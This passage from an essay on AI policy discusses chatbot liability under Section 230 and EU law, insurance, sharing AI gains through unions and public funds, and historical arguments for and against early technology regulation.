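Section 230 lets online services remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the rest, but it covers only what other people post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the law probably does not protect them. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it should not. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the theory that its app was a defective product. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

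A 2024 European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defect can win compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Liability is harder to apply when several companies contribute to a harm. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third let it control a machine. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. If a company with assets of $50 billion releases a system that does $1 trillion of harm, it can pay at most 5 per cent of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. The nuclear industry faced the same problem before Congress limited its liability.

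Compulsory insurance could help with smaller harms. AI insurers would have good reason to demand safer products, as insurers against electrical fires once did.

### Sharing the gains

Collective bargaining has already produced some rules on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American film and television writers got a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or reducing their pay by treating AI-written material as source material. The writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. Unions can also do little for people employers never hire, and the clearest sign of lost work so far is among beginners.

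A public fund could provide income to people without jobs. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed a national fund that would pay every American adult. Large companies would contribute 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, and a tax on land would provide the rest. His plan has not become law.

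Oil is easier to tax than AI because Alaska's deposits cannot be moved, whereas AI companies can move profits between countries, and most countries have no large AI company to tax. AI profits are also still small compared with what has been promised. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia makes about $260 billion a year in profit. An extra 10 per cent tax on that would give each American adult only about $100 a year.

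William Nordhaus found that past innovators kept little of the benefit from their innovations. If the same is true of AI developers, taxing their profits will raise little relative to the total gain. Most of the gain would go to customers and other businesses, where ordinary taxes on income and spending would reach more of it. A special tax on AI companies makes more sense if a few of them keep far more than past innovators did.

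### The case against early rules

Export restrictions on encryption provide some of the best evidence that regulation can delay a technology's benefits. For about two decades, until the late 1990s, the American government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. Vermeer found that the restrictions probably limited the spread of these products abroad, but that determined users still obtained them. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The restrictions also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States, which weakened the country's security. Software makers had built in a weak "export-grade" option, and in 2015 researchers were still finding dangerous flaws that resulted from it.

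Mobile phones are a second example. Engineers at Bell Laboratories outlined a cellular network in 1947, but the American regulator spent years deciding who should get the frequencies. Commercial service began in Japan in 1979, in the Nordic countries in 1981 and in Chicago only in 1983. In 1997 the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the delay had cost American consumers tens of billions of dollars a year.

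The encryption controls protected the government's ability to spy, and the phone regulator was dividing up a scarce resource, so neither case involved a rule meant to protect the public from an unproven technology. But both show the danger of requiring permission in advance, because a regulator can delay a product by doing nothing, and few people complain about missing something they have never used. Some participants in RAND's workshop also suspected that large AI companies had proposed licences to keep out smaller rivals.

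Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* argues that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. Its example is American railways, where the government regulated fares and workers' safety rather than tracks and switches. But in 1893 Congress did regulate railway equipment, requiring air brakes and automatic couplers because workers were losing their hands or dying when they joined wagons manually. Waiting for effects is also risky if AI can do damage before its release, as it did at Hugging Face.

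Genetic engineering shows that early caution need not do much lasting damage. In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume under restrictions. The feared microbes never appeared, and regulators later relaxed the rules, so the alarm may have been largely false. Even with the pause, patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria by the end of 1982.

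The biologists were a fairly small group who agreed about a narrow technical risk. AI developers are richer, compete harder and disagree about the danger. When an open letter proposed a pause in AI training in 2023, many of the people who signed it carried on. Rules for genetic engineering also failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of national regulations. Other researchers had known of his plans and not stopped him.

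August argues that registration, incident reports and audits would not require any company to slow down. They would also give governments some of the early evidence that David Collingridge thought regulators usually lacked. But registration could turn into licensing if a company had to wait for an official's approval. Congress could prevent that by letting a release go ahead unless the regulator objected within, say, thirty days, though an understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous model through.
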